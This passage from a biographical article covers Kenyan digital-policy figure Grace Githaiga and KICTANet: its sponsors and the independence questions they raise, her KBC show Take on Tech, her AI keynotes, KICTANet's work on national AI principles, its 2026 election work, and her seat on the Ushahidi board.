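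She thanked many sponsors and partners, including the UK government, the German development agency GIZ, Meta, the mobile operator Safaricom, Kenya's Communications Authority, ICANN and the Internet Society Foundation. Many had also supported the 2022 forum, where she gave special thanks to Meta, Safaricom, the Communications Authority and KENIC, which runs Kenya's .ke domain, for backing it over several years. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei was on the 2022 list but not the 2025 one.

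This raises a question about KICTANet's independence. Meta and Safaricom have a direct interest in the laws it discusses, and Githaiga and her co-authors list Facebook and Safaricom among the participants in the data protection process. The Communications Authority regulates the industry. KICTANet has some protection because it has so many sponsors that it could probably lose one without cancelling the forum. But several of them would prefer lighter regulation, and having more sponsors does not solve that problem. Githaiga did not discuss this in either speech, though she told the 2025 audience that the week included a meeting with donors on world politics and the future of funding for digital rights.

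### Television and artificial intelligence

Githaiga also presented *Take on Tech*, a weekly television talk show on the state broadcaster, KBC, that explained technology in everyday language. Paradigm Initiative mentions the show in its 2021 biography of her. A national channel could reach people who would never join a policy mailing list, but no viewing figures are available.

Her main statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a 2025 keynote at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi, which dealt with training, the inclusion of young people and public awareness. At the Kenya IGF that May, she named "creating an ecosystem for AI and emerging technologies" as one of the subjects to explore. These broad aims are in keeping with her earlier work on community radio.

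KICTANet's *Kenya AI Statement of Priniciples Workshop* describes how more than 120 people from government, universities, companies and civil society met to refine a set of national principles meant to make AI in Kenya safe, ethical, inclusive and trustworthy. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Kenya*, KICTANet says that it "continues to shape Kenya's AI strategy", but it does not identify a passage in the strategy that it changed.

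By late 2026, KICTANet was focusing largely on the general election due in August 2027. *KICTANet Warns Election Rules Lag Behind Influencers* (Ngugi, 2026) reports on a KICTANet study of people who discuss politics on social media. Kenya wrote its campaign rules for rallies, billboards and broadcasting, but much of the campaign now takes place in short videos and WhatsApp groups. KICTANet wanted clear rules for influencers instead of criminal penalties and internet shutdowns. Earlier that year, it had challenged the Treasury's draft regulations for e-Citizen, the government's online services platform. Githaiga's personal role in this work is undocumented.

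### Board seat and recognition

Githaiga joined the board of Ushahidi, a Kenyan non-profit that makes software for collecting and mapping reports from the public. ICEGOV says she had "recently" joined and calls her KICTANet's co-convenor, so she probably joined between 2015 and 2021. She also sat on advisory committees of several technology organisations, which ICEGOV does not name. In 2019 UNESCO invited her to its World Press Freedom Day conference.

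Her biographies list posts, research and public speaking, but no awards, and no other source records one.
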